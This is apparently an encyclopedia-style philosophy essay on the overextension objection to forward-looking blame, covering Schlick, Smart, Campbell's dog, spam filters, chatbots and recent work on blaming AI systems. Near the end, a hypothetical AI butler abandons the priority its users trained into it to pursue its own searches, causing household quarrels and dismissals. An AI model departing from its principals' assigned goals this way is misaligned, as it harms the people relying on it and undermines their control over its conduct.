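# The overextension objection to forward-looking blame

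## Blame that looks to the future

The overextension objection is an argument against forward-looking theories of blame, which justify blaming people by the good that it does. People who face reproach for lying or carelessness tend to lie less and take more care, and on these theories that is the main reason reproaching them is acceptable. Critics answer that many things besides people respond to correction. A dog improves after a scolding, an email filter after its user corrects it, and a thermostat after someone turns a screw. If openness to improvement makes a person a proper object of blame, the critics argue, then the dog, the filter and the thermostat are proper objects of blame too, which is absurd. The strength of the argument depends on what blame is and on how exactly the theories tie it to improvement.

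### What blame is

Blame is a negative response to someone for something wrong or bad in their actions, attitudes or character. It can be private, as when a man resents his brother for years and never mentions it, or it can be an open reproach with a demand for an apology. Philosophers disagree about what these responses have in common. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) include a judgement that the offender showed ill will, an emotion such as indignation, a desire that the offender had not acted badly, and a protest, which may take any of the other three forms.

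Private blame is a problem for forward-looking theories, though most of the dispute over them doesn't depend on solving it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that theories which define blame by its function, such as sending a moral message to the wrongdoer, have trouble accounting for blame that nobody expresses. Theories that justify blame by its effect on the wrongdoer have much the same difficulty, since a grudge he never hears about will not improve him. Forward-looking theories fit open reproach best, and their defenders have to treat silent resentment as something like a by-product of a habit that does good on the whole.

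In ordinary speech, "to blame" can also mean only "the cause", as when people say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, the cat for a broken vase, or a faulty thermostat for a cold house. The objection concerns the kind of blame that a person gives up when forgiving someone, not this causal sense.

Much recent work on that kind of blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson drew attention to what he called reactive attitudes: gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings and other responses to the good will, ill will or indifference of the people we deal with. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you just as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson thought that a demand for a reasonable degree of regard from other people lies behind this resentment.

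### Desert and effects

The traditional justification of blame is that the wrongdoer deserves it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* traces one version of this view to Kant. In that version, praise and blame are right because a person freely chooses her actions, and in blaming her, others recognise her as the one who chose. The blame is justified by what she has already done, even if she never improves.

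Forward-looking theories justify blame by its good effects, above all on the target's later behaviour. If a student copies an essay, a believer in desert thinks the teacher's reproach is right because the student chose to cheat, while a forward-looking theorist thinks it is right because it will make the student, and perhaps the rest of the class, less likely to cheat in future. The two usually agree about whom to blame and differ only in unusual cases, such as when the teacher discovers the cheating on the last day of the last course the student will ever take.

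Klampfer (2014), in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, sets out several reasons to give up desert. The most serious involves determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. On this argument, a person deserves something on some basis only if they are responsible for that basis, and responsibility requires a will that earlier causes do not fix. Nobody has such a will in a deterministic world, so nobody deserves anything. Klampfer admits that stating the argument this simply makes it less accurate, and many philosophers (the compatibilists) deny that responsibility needs freedom of that sort. He adds the practical worry that if people deserve things only for what they freely contribute, judging desert means separating that contribution from talent, upbringing and luck, and nobody knows how to do that precisely.

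A forward-looking theorist avoids both problems, since blame can change behaviour whether or not determinism is true. Klampfer also argues that the approach is compatible with the idea of responsibility. On his definition, calling someone responsible means that praise or blame is an appropriate response to them for what they did, which leaves open whether "appropriate" means fair or useful. Usefulness can qualify because the likely effect of blame on a person's future conduct is a fact about that person.

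Strawson was not satisfied with this kind of answer. In his lecture, an imagined opponent complains that success in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it, and Strawson agrees that the forward-looking account has a gap. The overextension objection is more concrete and easier to test than this complaint about people's reasons for blaming, because it is about which things a forward-looking theory counts as proper objects of blame.

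### Schlick and Smart

Moritz Schlick gave an especially plain version of the theory in 1930, in "When Is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics*. Schlick was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers hostile to traditional metaphysics, and he thought the problem of free will was a confusion about words. *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell, 1951) summarises the chapter. Schlick holds that punishment is educative, because it gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to imitate it, and that retaliation for its own sake has no place in a civilised society. On his view, to ask who is responsible for an act is to ask whom to punish or reward in order to influence how people act. He called this the question of "the correct point of application of the motive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's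 *Moral Responsibility*).

The formula explains many ordinary judgements. A criminal's vicious tendencies may go back to a great-grandparent, but nobody can measure the great-grandparent's contribution or do anything about it now, so people do not hold the great-grandparent responsible. When one man forces another to act by threatening him, people blame the one who made the threat. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that, for Schlick, this is because society wants to change the threatener's behaviour. Schlick also thinks people hesitate to punish the severely mentally ill because promises and threats would not change how they act.

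J. J. C. Smart reached a similar position in "Free will, praise and blame" (1961). He distinguished blame from what he called dispraise, which is only grading something low, as a shopper grades apples. One can dispraise a young philosopher's clumsy prose in a letter of recommendation without blaming him for it. Blame adds the claim that the person is responsible, by which Smart meant only that the person would have refrained if given a motive to do so.

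Smart illustrates this with two schoolboys who neglect their homework, in a passage that Jefferson (2019) quotes in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments make no difference to whether he will do the same again. The other boy is lazy, and such measures do work on him. Smart grants that the lazy boy's conduct may be entirely the product of his environment, but a threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. There is therefore a point in holding the lazy boy responsible, but not Tommy. Blame can influence only the lazy boy, and for Smart that is enough to make him responsible and Tommy not, even though the boys do not differ in having some special freedom of the will.

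This is the moral influence theory, on which an agent is responsible if praise and blame can improve its conduct. Smart (1984) later considered two harder cases. A man carrying a charity's money hands it to a robber who threatens to shoot him. A secret agent under the same threat gives away the names of his colleagues. Smart considers both men equally free because each does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, yet people blame only the secret agent. Smart's explanation is that censuring the secret agent may encourage other secret agents to hold out, while it is better for a charity to lose its money than for a man to lose his life. The benefit comes from influencing other people's behaviour, as it does when punishment deters imitators in Schlick's account.

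Smart's discussion of the kleptomaniac, whom the threat of punishment does not deter from stealing, returns the focus to the person being blamed. Whether someone can be influenced by threats "or by reasonable argument" about the likely consequences could serve as a test of diminished responsibility. Smart was not certain that the law is right to be lenient in such cases, because sane offenders might fool the court psychiatrists and so not be deterred.

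Smart mentions threats and reasonable argument together, as two things that may or may not work on a person. But an argument about consequences works only on someone who can follow it, whereas a threatening tone also works on many creatures that can't follow any argument. Nothing in the basic theory makes this difference matter, which gives the overextension objection much of its force.

### Three questions about blame

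When something goes wrong, we can ask whether a person or thing is responsible, whether that person or thing is a fit target of blame, and whether the blame would help. People often answer one of these questions when they mean to answer another.

Responsibility, in this sense, concerns a particular act. A woman who knocks over a child because someone pushed her is not responsible for the injury. She is still a fit target of blame, because that depends on what kind of thing she is, and others can blame her for what she does on other occasions. Strawson draws this distinction by looking at excuses. "He was pushed" and "he didn't know" do not affect a person's general standing, whereas "he's only a child" invites people to stop resenting him altogether and to think about training him, which Strawson calls the objective attitude. Jefferson similarly separates being a responsible agent, which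 for her means being the right kind of creature for praise and blame, from being blameworthy for a specific action.

Whether blame would help depends on the occasion. An adult who has broken a promise may be fully responsible and a fit target for blame, but so proud that reproach will only make him worse. Klampfer, following the philosopher Neil Levy, notes that treating someone as responsible may be useful even when they are not. A parent may speak sternly to a toddler for the effect, without believing that the toddler is really to blame.

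On the crudest reading of Schlick, the question of whether blame would help replaces the other two. Campbell inferred that a dead man could not be responsible for anything, because he can no longer be punished, although historians regularly hold the dead responsible. Bonicalzi is unpersuaded. She argues that Schlick cares whether punishment could in principle influence the person in whom the causes of the act came together, even if nobody can punish that person now. Campbell had considered a reading of this kind and thought it gave up the essence of the theory, control over future conduct. Whatever Schlick himself would have said, Bonicalzi's reading is more useful because it allows the theory to count the dead as responsible for what they did.

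Jefferson, who defends a modern descendant of Smart's theory, loosens the link between blame's justification and its effects in another way. In Jefferson's version, the general tendency of the whole practice of holding people responsible justifies it, so a single reproach can be justified even if it has no effect. Both versions still claim that something is a fit target for blame if blame can improve it, whether or not blaming it now would do any good. The overextension objection is about that claim, so pointing out that scolding a particular dog would be useless does not answer it.

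### Six test cases

Any forward-looking theory of blame faces considerable difficulty when we consider the following cases together: a thermostat, a spam filter, a dog, a small child, an adult and a chatbot.

The thermostat is an ordinary household one that turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point. Turning the dial or repairing the mechanism changes its behaviour, but shouting at it does not. The spam filter learns from its mistakes. Each time a user moves a message into or out of the junk folder, the filter adjusts how heavily it counts certain words or senders. The user's correction marks an error and makes it less likely to recur, which is also part of what blame does.

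A dog that steals food from the table may stop after a few scoldings, and Campbell used such a dog as an example against Schlick. A child of about three who hits her brother will also respond to a scolding, and she may have some idea of why hitting is wrong. An adult can understand the accusation, dispute it, offer an excuse or admit that it is just. Ordinary adults are the standard example of fit targets of blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally suppose that animals and very young children lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Small children are still a hard case, because parents hold them responsible in a way and expect them to grow into full responsibility.

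The chatbot is built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, using an automatic procedure that gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text more accurately. Further training turns the model into an assistant. People or other models write and grade sample answers, software checks the results of tasks such as programming, and the procedure adjusts the weights again to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. After release, the company can retrain the model or rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

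By contrast, when a user scolds the chatbot for a careless answer, the scolding becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. That reply may well contain an apology and a better answer, but the model's weights don't change. The improvement usually lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the product stores notes for later use or the company adds the exchange to its training data.

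## The objection, premise by premise

### Campbell's dog

Campbell argued against Schlick in 1951 with the example of a dog that runs off with the chops its master was going to have for lunch. The master's punishment educates the dog, which is afterwards less inclined to steal. If finding out who is responsible is only a matter of finding out whom to punish, and punishment is only a form of education, then people ought to hold the dog morally responsible, but they don't. Later writers on the overextension objection still cite this example.

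Schlick was open to this kind of reply because he presented his theory as an account of what "moral responsibility" means in ordinary language. Campbell therefore looked for cases in which ordinary speakers would disagree with it. His cases include the dog and the dead. If competent speakers agree that the theory is wrong about even one such case, it doesn't capture what they mean.

Campbell thought that people excuse the dog because they suppose it "couldn't help it". They see its theft as part of a chain of causes and effects, whereas they usually believe that a human thief could have done otherwise. He concluded that ordinary responsibility requires a will that earlier causes do not fix. This explanation is less convincing than the example, since someone who believes that causes determine human thefts just as thoroughly can still decline to blame dogs, perhaps because a dog has no idea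 that the chops belong to anybody. The objection needs only the judgement that the dog is not responsible, whatever the reason.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, and with the thermostat and the spam filter added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anything whose later behaviour we can improve by acting on it is a fit target of blame.
2. We can improve the later behaviour of dogs, spam filters and thermostats by acting on them.
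3. Therefore dogs, spam filters and thermostats are fit targets of blame.
4. But dogs, spam filters and thermostats are not fit targets of blame.
5. Therefore premise 1 is false.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that dogs, filters and thermostats can change for the better. A forward-looking theorist therefore has to reject premise 1 or argue that premise 4 is false.

Premise 1 applies to every modifiable system, meaning anything whose future behaviour people can change by any means. Schlick and Smart held narrower views. Schlick was looking for the right place to apply a motive, and Smart's lazy schoolboy is responsible because threats and promises work on him. A cold household can fix its thermostat by turning a screw, but that isn't blaming the thermostat, and it doesn't give it a motive. The thermostat is therefore a weaker example than it looks, because someone who justifies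 blame by its effects has no reason to blame something that blame doesn't affect.

The critic needs a first premise closer to what the theorists believe, namely that anything whose later behaviour we can improve *by blaming it* is a fit target of blame. This premise covers only blame-sensitive systems, which register blame itself and change their behaviour as a result, so it excludes the ordinary thermostat. The critic must still show that some blame-sensitive system would be an absurd target of blame.

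### Systems that register blame

Registering blame takes more than reacting to its sound. Suppose an engineer fits the thermostat with a microphone, so that any loud sound makes it raise the temperature by a degree. Shouting an accusation at the thermostat would then raise the temperature, but only because the shout is loud, and slamming a door would have the same effect.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, set a higher standard. They argue that blame can modify a system's behaviour only if the system recognises blame as such and processes it in a way that eventually changes what it does. They describe two ways to build such a system. It could alert a human supervisor after registering a number of reproaches, and the supervisor would judge whether they are fair and reprogram it. Or it could be trained on a large collection of examples of blame, then treat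 each new reproach as feedback and update itself. They see no obstacle in principle, because using blame as feedback is just a form of learning.

A spam filter with a "not spam" button is a rough everyday approximation. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that such filters depend on feedback because people differ about what counts as junk. A standard design, the naive Bayes classifier, estimates the probability that a message is junk from features such as its words, capital letters and punctuation. It calculates how much more common each feature is in junk than in good mail, then multiplies these ratios as if they were independent evidence.

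A single word can illustrate the effect of a correction. Suppose the filter has a record of fifty messages containing "invoice", forty of them in the junk folder. For a new message with that word and no other telling features, it estimates the probability of junk at 40/50, or 80 per cent. A small business owner then finds ten real invoices among the forty and clicks "not spam" on each. The record now has thirty junk messages and twenty good ones, so the estimate falls to 30/50, or 60 per cent. If the filter bins everything above 70 per cent, the next invoice will reach the inbox.

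Working mail systems have arrangements of this kind. The University of California, Santa Barbara, tells users of its Google mail that marking a message as "not spam" trains the filter and moves the message to the inbox. Apache SpamAssassin's *How can my users feed back mail for the Bayesian learner?* suggests that administrators give users a shared folder for messages that the filter wrongly marked as spam. A scheduled program can then use those messages to update the filter's database.

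Clicking the button is in some ways like making a complaint, but the filter receives only the correction, not the anger. The record changes in the same way whether the click comes from an owner furious about a missed payment, a bored owner, or a child who hits the button by accident. A defender of Schlick could say that the filter registers corrections, not blame.

This defence is fragile, because a programmer could replace the button with a box for written complaints and have a language model separate the reproaches from the thanks before anything in the database changes. Chatbots can already recognise a written reproach. And on a purely forward-looking theory, it is hard to see why the anger should matter if correction without it does the same good.

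A better defence relies on Schlick's word "motive". A spam filter has a table of counts, and calling a count a motive stretches the word. Altehenger and Menges limit their discussion to systems with something like beliefs, something like goals and the ability to act on the two together, and a simple filter probably has no goals. But Campbell's dog has motives, and Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing AI systems have goals of the minimal kind they describe. The theorist also has to explain why, if the point of blame is better behaviour, a system is a fit target when blame improves it by changing its motives but not when blame improves it just as much by changing its counts.

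### Whether dogs and filters are beyond blame

Most people would accept premise 4 without argument, but it is more secure for some examples than for others. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) begins with the usual view that computers and cars are not moral agents. On this view, children in a playground are agents, but a passer-by would be reluctant to hold them morally responsible. Dogs in a park may also be agents of some sort, and they play by tacit rules, but not moral ones.

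In *Blame as participant anger*, Behdadi (2024) disagrees about the children and the dogs, treating moral agency as a social matter and arguing that young children, nonhuman animals and adults with late-stage dementia may all qualify as participants in practices of moral responsibility. If that is right, Campbell's dog is a weaker counterexample than it seems. But Schlick gains little from this, because the dog would qualify through its part in a shared social life, not because punishment works on it.

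It is hard to imagine a similar case for blaming the spam filter, which is beyond blame if anything is. But a defender of Schlick can deny that the filter has motives. That reply doesn't work for the dog, which has motives that punishment can influence, but at least one philosopher doubts that the dog is beyond blame.

### Who is responsible and what justifies blame

So far the argument has treated forward-looking theories as theories about who is responsible. Some of them are only about what justifies blaming people who are responsible, and the objection is much weaker against those.

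Smart used influence to decide both who is responsible and what to do with them. Jefferson does too, although the influence that matters to her is on a creature's moral agency and not merely on its behaviour. She contrasts this approach with a hybrid theory, in which an independent test determines who is responsible and the effects of blame determine only what to do with those who pass. The philosopher Manuel Vargas makes roughly this division in *Building Better Beings* (2013). A hybrid theorist does not need either version of premise 1 and can say that the dog fails the independent test, however well punishment works.

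The hybrid theorist has a different problem. If good effects justify blaming the people who pass the test, and scolding a dog has similar good effects, it isn't obvious what would be wrong with blaming the dog. Altehenger and Menges accept the equivalent result for machines, allowing that blaming an AI system might make sense even if no such system could be blameworthy. One of their examples is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can protest against how it endangers them and show one another which standards they care about, even if the car registers none of it. Altehenger and Menges conclude only that there is some reason to blame such systems, though other reasons might outweigh it.

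Benefits to bystanders can't determine who is a fit target for blame. If they could, an ordinary thermostat would qualify, since a cold family might well feel closer after cursing it together. Innocent people could qualify too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's objection to Smart that blame concerns the individual who did wrong, while an interest in good outcomes extends to anyone our responses might influence. The encyclopedia adds that, in exceptional cases, this interest could favour treating someone we know to be innocent as blameworthy. A forward-looking theory of fit targets therefore has to be based only on blame's effects on the target.

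### Feigned blame and the wrong sort of basis

Vargas is a forward-looking theorist himself, but he presses the overextension objection against older versions of the theory. Praise and blame can have good effects on infants and some animals, so a traditional moral influence theory has to count them as responsible agents. His own theory avoids this by requiring a sensitivity to moral considerations. He also objects that the traditional theory has no place for the difference between sincere and pretended blame, because it evaluates both only by how well they work. Suppose a two-year-old empties a bag of flour over the kitchen floor, and her father pretends to be stern and says he is very disappointed. If his brother-in-law had done it as a joke, the father would have been really angry.

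On Vargas's account, sincere blame includes a judgement that the target is a responsible agent. The father makes no such judgement about his daughter. By Schlick's standard he ought to, since a scolding can change her motives. Similarly, a man who swears at his spam filter for blocking an invoice doesn't usually believe that the filter has wronged him.

The problem of sincerity is closely related to the complaint in Strawson's lecture that effectiveness is the wrong sort of basis for blame. In an imaginary debate about determinism, an "optimist" says that people withhold blame from someone who was insane, coerced or ignorant because blame is not generally an effective way to regulate behaviour in such cases. A "pessimist" then asks why blame is justified when those conditions are absent. The optimist's only answer is that blame is then effective, which the pessimist considers both insufficient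 and the wrong sort of answer.

If the only problem were that effectiveness is not sufficient for blame, a theorist could add conditions until the theory no longer covered the dog and the filter. Those conditions would not answer the complaint that effectiveness is the wrong sort of basis for blame. A theory that picked out exactly the people whom ordinary morality blames, but on the ground that scolding works on them, would give the right verdict in every case for a reason that hardly any blamer has in mind. A woman who resents her business partner for cheating her would still resent the cheating if she learned that he was past improving. The complaint is therefore independent of the overextension objection. It does help explain why the objection is persuasive, since people who decline to blame the dog are not doing so because they doubt that punishment works.

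Jefferson answers by separating the evaluation of the act from the choice of a response. She agrees that only the past can settle whether someone acted with ill will. But people still have to decide what response is appropriate, and here she appeals to the response's effects on relationships and on the development of moral agency. This answers a good part of the complaint. However, a believer in desert will say that the ill will already makes resentment appropriate, leaving nothing for the effects to justify.

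It is also unclear how far Strawson shared the pessimist's view. McGeer (2014) reads the lecture as a consequentialist defence of responsibility, though Jefferson calls this interpretation controversial. Strawson wanted to reconcile the two sides and thought he could do so by giving the optimist more to say.

### Revising ordinary belief

A forward-looking theorist can also agree that nobody blames dogs but deny that this matters. Schlick could not give this reply, because he claimed to be explaining what people mean. It was open to Smart, who, according to Jefferson, wanted to give up every belief and emotion that he thought depended on a will free from causes. A theory meant to correct common opinion can be expected to conflict with it in places.

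Campbell's explanation of the dog helps a revisionist of this kind. If he was right that people excuse the dog only because they believe humans have a will that earlier causes do not determine, then someone who thinks humans have no such will has a reason to distrust the verdict, since it would rest on a false contrast between humans and dogs. To use the dog against a revisionist, the critic needs a better reason for excusing it, such as its inability to understand what it did wrong.

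Like Campbell, Vargas (2006) believes that commonsense thinking about responsibility conflicts with determinism at a deep level, but in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency* he concludes that the thinking should change. He calls his position moderate revisionism and sets two standards for the new theory. It has to fit a scientifically plausible picture of the world, and the less it depends on future science the better. It also has to justify a sizable part of people's existing practices, attitudes and beliefs about responsibility, in a way that fits with their other justified norms.

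Critics may complain that a revised theory of responsibility is no longer about responsibility. Vargas replies that the name is secondary, because even if his theory were only about "responsibility*", it would still explain when people are entitled to treat one another in the ways characteristic of responsibility. He also thinks that preserving most of those ways of thinking and acting justifies keeping the original word.

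A theory that makes spam filters fit targets of blame does well by the scientific standard, since it requires nothing that science might fail to find. It preserves less of ordinary practice than it first seems to, even though it leaves the verdicts on adults alone and only adds some new targets. People who regard someone as a fit target of blame may also expect an explanation or an apology from that person, and may eventually forgive them. None of these responses makes sense toward a spam filter that is just a table of word counts. So either the filter is a fit target in name only, or being a fit target no longer involves much of what people care about in blame.

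Jefferson says that anyone who proposes to revise the idea of responsibility has to show that the revision is an improvement. Philosophers who want to abandon desert have arguments for doing so, such as the argument from determinism. An argument for blaming the filter is much harder to find, because clicking the button works just as well if nobody regards it as blame. The counterintuitive result counts against a revisionist theory, though it doesn't refute it, and in the filter's case the revision has almost no benefit to outweigh that result. The revision may be easier to justify for small children, if they grow up to be more responsible when adults treat them as answerable a little before they really are.

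### Possible replies

A forward-looking theorist who wants to answer the objection can:

- accept the result, at least for some machines. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, takes on the near-consensus that robots cannot be morally responsible by looking closely at how people's responsibility practices actually work;
- count only influence that works by giving the target a reason, which excludes the screwdriver;
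- require reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when the reasons differ;
- require moral sensitivity, the capacity to detect specifically moral considerations and to be moved by them;
- require that the target can take part in giving and asking for reasons, for instance by answering an accusation;
- treat being a fit target as a matter of degree, as Jefferson does when she describes children as partially responsible.

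## Accepting that blame has no special boundary

A defender of forward-looking blame can accept the objection's conclusion and say that blame is one way of shaping behaviour among many, and that anything it works on is a fit target. A dog that stops stealing after a scolding is then a fit target, like Smart's lazy schoolboy. The defender gives up the usual view, which Delon describes, that only moral agents are open to resentment and judgements of responsibility. The philosophers who come closest to this reply have different reasons for it, and their arguments don't all allow the same targets.

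### Arneson's version of Smart

The philosopher Richard Arneson restated Smart's theory in "The Smart Theory of Moral Responsibility and Desert" (2003). In a passage that Klampfer quotes, Arneson says that a responsible agent is a fit object of praise or blame for what she has done, and that "influenceability" makes her one. She is influenceable with respect to an act if praising or blaming her for it would improve the future by changing how likely she is to act similarly again.

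This wording excludes the ordinary thermostat, which blame can't improve, and it doesn't count benefits to bystanders. Jefferson reports Arneson's point that a utilitarian like Smart could still favour holding a boy responsible if the overall effects were good enough. But whether to hold him responsible would be a separate question from whether he is responsible.

Arneson also disagrees with Smart about emotion. He thinks resentment and similar attitudes may be worth keeping for their effects, even if Smart was right that they involve mistakes about free will. Gogoshin similarly suggests that people may prevent more wrongdoing when their resentment is authentic, and that authentic resentment may depend on believing that the wrongdoer ought to have done otherwise. If so, blame may work best for people who don't accept the forward-looking theory.

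Arneson's definition doesn't exclude Campbell's dog unless the word "agent" adds a requirement. Jefferson also credits Arneson, along with Vargas and McGeer, with the idea that holding people responsible should foster moral agency and not just good behaviour. That idea would exclude the dog, but only by adding a condition about what the target can understand, so someone who relies on influenceability alone has to include the dog.

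The definition also has odd results for people. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist while texting and is so shaken that she will never touch her phone at the wheel again. Blaming her can't make her any less likely to do it again, so on a strict reading she isn't responsible for the accident. Klampfer defends influenceability and accepts results of roughly this kind. If two people do the same wrong for the same reason, he is willing to blame the more stubborn one heavily and the responsive one only lightly. He points out that people already tolerate fairly big differences between the sentences that courts give for similar offences. This comparison supports his view less than he suggests, because a judge who gives the remorseful driver a light sentence still finds her guilty.

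### Blame as a sting

Gogoshin reaches a similar position by looking at how people actually blame one another. Like Strawson, she thinks a responsible agent is a fitting target of people's responsibility practices. She thinks people use those practices to respond to behaviour and to teach it.

One of Gogoshin's examples is a man who has promised to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. The man learns from the resentment that his friend is disappointed, and it gives him new things to do, such as apologising. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never heard about the match, or had heard and not minded. Gogoshin assumes that an adult without an excuse already knew that promises matter, so the man doesn't learn this from the resentment. The resentment adds a sting, which is a non-moral reason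 not to break promises. To be moved by it, the man only has to care what other people think of him.

Gogoshin describes this as conditioning. Conditioned behaviour continues after the reward or punishment stops, so if the man now keeps his promises, it may be impossible to tell whether he does so because promises matter or because resentment once hurt him. People seldom try to find out, since they ask for reasons mainly when something has gone wrong, and then they often get a rationalisation. People tend to assume a good motive when someone behaves well, so a person who helps only to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as anyone else. Gogoshin concludes that the practices set a standard of performance, and that people are in effect programming one another. A robot that could reliably follow the moral norms of its social role would meet that standard.

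This argument starts from sensitivity to blame but ends with reliable good behaviour, which is different. Gogoshin herself says that humans need the sting of blame to learn to comply, whereas designers could build compliance into a robot. A delivery robot that never breaks a rule and can't take in a complaint would be responsible by her standard but not by Arneson's. The reverse is probably true of Campbell's dog. Gogoshin accepts that it might never be appropriate to blame such a robot, citing the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between the conditions for being responsible and those for actively blaming someone. But that distinction is little help here to a theory on which something is a fit target for blame *because* blame improves it.

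Gogoshin also describes a robot that would suit the theory better, with a learning system that would treat people's negative reactions as a signal to avoid repeating the behaviour. She thinks a forward-looking theorist could count this robot as fully responsible. Her dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, is closer to this version, since it identifies responsible agency with susceptibility to praise and blame.

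### Gogoshin's challenge to McGeer

McGeer thinks that other people's reactions, and the need to justify oneself to them, scaffold moral agency. Gogoshin agrees that people couldn't develop into responsible agents without such reactions, but denies that the reactions are enough to make anyone sensitive to moral reasons. Blame can even get in the way, since a man worried about his own embarrassment may think less about the friend he let down. Blame also mostly responds to past, visible and unusual conduct, so someone who relied on it for moral guidance would learn little about anything else. In her dissertation, Gogoshin adds that doing the right thing sometimes means defying people who blame you for it. That takes what she calls moral autonomy, a direct sensitivity to moral considerations whatever other people think. She suspects that people acquire it largely through things other than blame,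 such as a good upbringing.

Gogoshin is right that a sting doesn't guarantee moral insight. It is less clear that blame directly influences only behaviour, because reproaches are hard to divide into a sting and a message. "You left me on the stairs with a wardrobe for two hours" hurts partly because of what the man learns from it. He may have known that promises matter without picturing his friend on the stairs. Gogoshin also objects that blame's indirect influence on moral understanding can't guarantee results, but neither can its influence on behaviour, since people often respond to blame by blaming someone else. Her argument makes it plausible that much blame works by conditioning, but not that all of it does.

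### The functions of blame

Altehenger and Menges argue that people have some reason to extend blame to a new kind of thing if blaming it would still do enough of the good that blame usually does. They then go through the functions of blame to see which ones it would still serve if the target were an AI system.

Retribution would not justify blaming a machine. Altehenger and Menges doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they don't see how blame could harm a machine. Current AI systems plausibly feel no pain, it takes a fair amount of anthropomorphism to suppose that they want to avoid blame, and it isn't clear that they have interests at all.

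Changing behaviour is more promising, provided the system can learn from blame. It might be easier than with people, because a machine that had learned from blame would not lapse through weakness of will, and a well-programmed one would not try to shift the blame. This seems too optimistic about language models, because a fault removed in training can return when a user words the request differently.

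Blame also serves to start a conversation about whether what someone did was acceptable. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, could take part in one, because not even the designers knew why a system reached one conclusion and not another. Chatbots now readily explain their answers when criticised, but the doubt was about whether such explanations reveal how the system reached its answer. In any case, they argue, the conversation can be worth having without the wrongdoer. People still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, and this helps them recognise moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. Protest and signalling don't need the wrongdoer's participation either.

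The last function is managing relationships. T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone is roughly recognizing that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges illustrate this with the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The butler's employer might give the job of drawing up the staff plan to someone else if he found the butler careless at it. Suppose an AI system does the butler's work. Its users have trained it to put the staff plan first, but after a long time it starts to prioritize searching the internet for deals, and the household falls into quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one. On Altehenger and Menges's view, they have blamed it, much as donors blame a charity when they cut their donations after it misuses the money.

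Most of these benefits go to people other than the target, so they can't show that the target is fit to be blamed. Blame doesn't improve the butler's replacement, since its users get rid of it. Only the behaviour-changing function clearly depends on the target's later conduct. Altehenger and Menges don't claim that the benefits show fitness, since their case for blaming AI systems doesn't require the systems to be blameworthy. Someone who finds it absurd to call a machine a fit target could agree with nearly all of this.

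### Blaming and training

Jefferson complains that Smart's theory makes it hard to distinguish holding someone responsible from operant conditioning, which is training by reward and punishment. When a one-year-old hits someone, Jefferson takes the child's hand away and says "no". When little Jane kicks Jimmy, Jefferson tells her it was wrong, asks how she would feel if someone did it to her, and probably cancels her half hour of computer games. Jefferson expects some understanding from Jane but not from the one-year-old. If both responses are just ways of shaping behaviour, that difference no longer seems important.

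A defender can answer that the two techniques differ greatly in what they can achieve. Once Jane understands why kicking is wrong, she has a reason not to push Jimmy off the swing either, although nobody has punished her for that. Gogoshin could add that she doesn't deny the value of acting for moral reasons. She calls this moral autonomy, and thinks blame is not a reliable way to detect or produce it.

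But Gogoshin also says that people don't regard mature adults as fitting targets of behavioural management, and that good teachers explain more as children grow up. If blame is mostly behavioural management, then adults are worse targets for it than small children. Jefferson similarly warns that if responsibility were measured by how easily someone is influenced, children would be more responsible than adults. A defender could accept this too, and conclude that people should blame one another less. That might be good advice, but it would cast doubt on whether adults are fit to be blamed, and they are the one group that everyone else in the debate treats as clearly fit.

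### Harsh treatment

Accepting the conclusion doesn't directly license severity towards a dog or a toddler, even if severity works on both. It can still be wrong to blame a fit target, because on a forward-looking theory the fear and pain that blame causes count against it, whoever feels them. If a calm "no" works as well as shouting, shouting is wrong. Jefferson adds that a theorist can judge blame by its effects without judging everything else in morality that way, and can therefore recognise a right not to be blamed when one isn't blameworthy.

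Under this reply, that right protects fewer creatures than it does under Jefferson's own theory. Jefferson discusses severely autistic teenagers with intellectual disabilities who don't speak and who attack their families in moments of stress. She thinks restraint and some management of their behaviour are clearly necessary, but that treating them as fully blameworthy would lack compassion and misunderstand moral agency. If anyone whom blame improves is a fit target for it, so are these teenagers whenever angry reproach makes their attacks even slightly rarer. The defender can still say that the reproach is cruel and that gentler methods would work better. But a mother who doesn't shout at her son because he can't understand what he did has a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on how well shouting works. The defender has to give up that reason, which seems to me the most serious problem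 with the reply.

Extending blame to machines risks much less harm, since harsh words to a chatbot mistreat nobody if blame doesn't hurt AI systems. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a military robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that would represent an action as wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and make the robot revise how it rates its options, without the robot feeling anything unpleasant.

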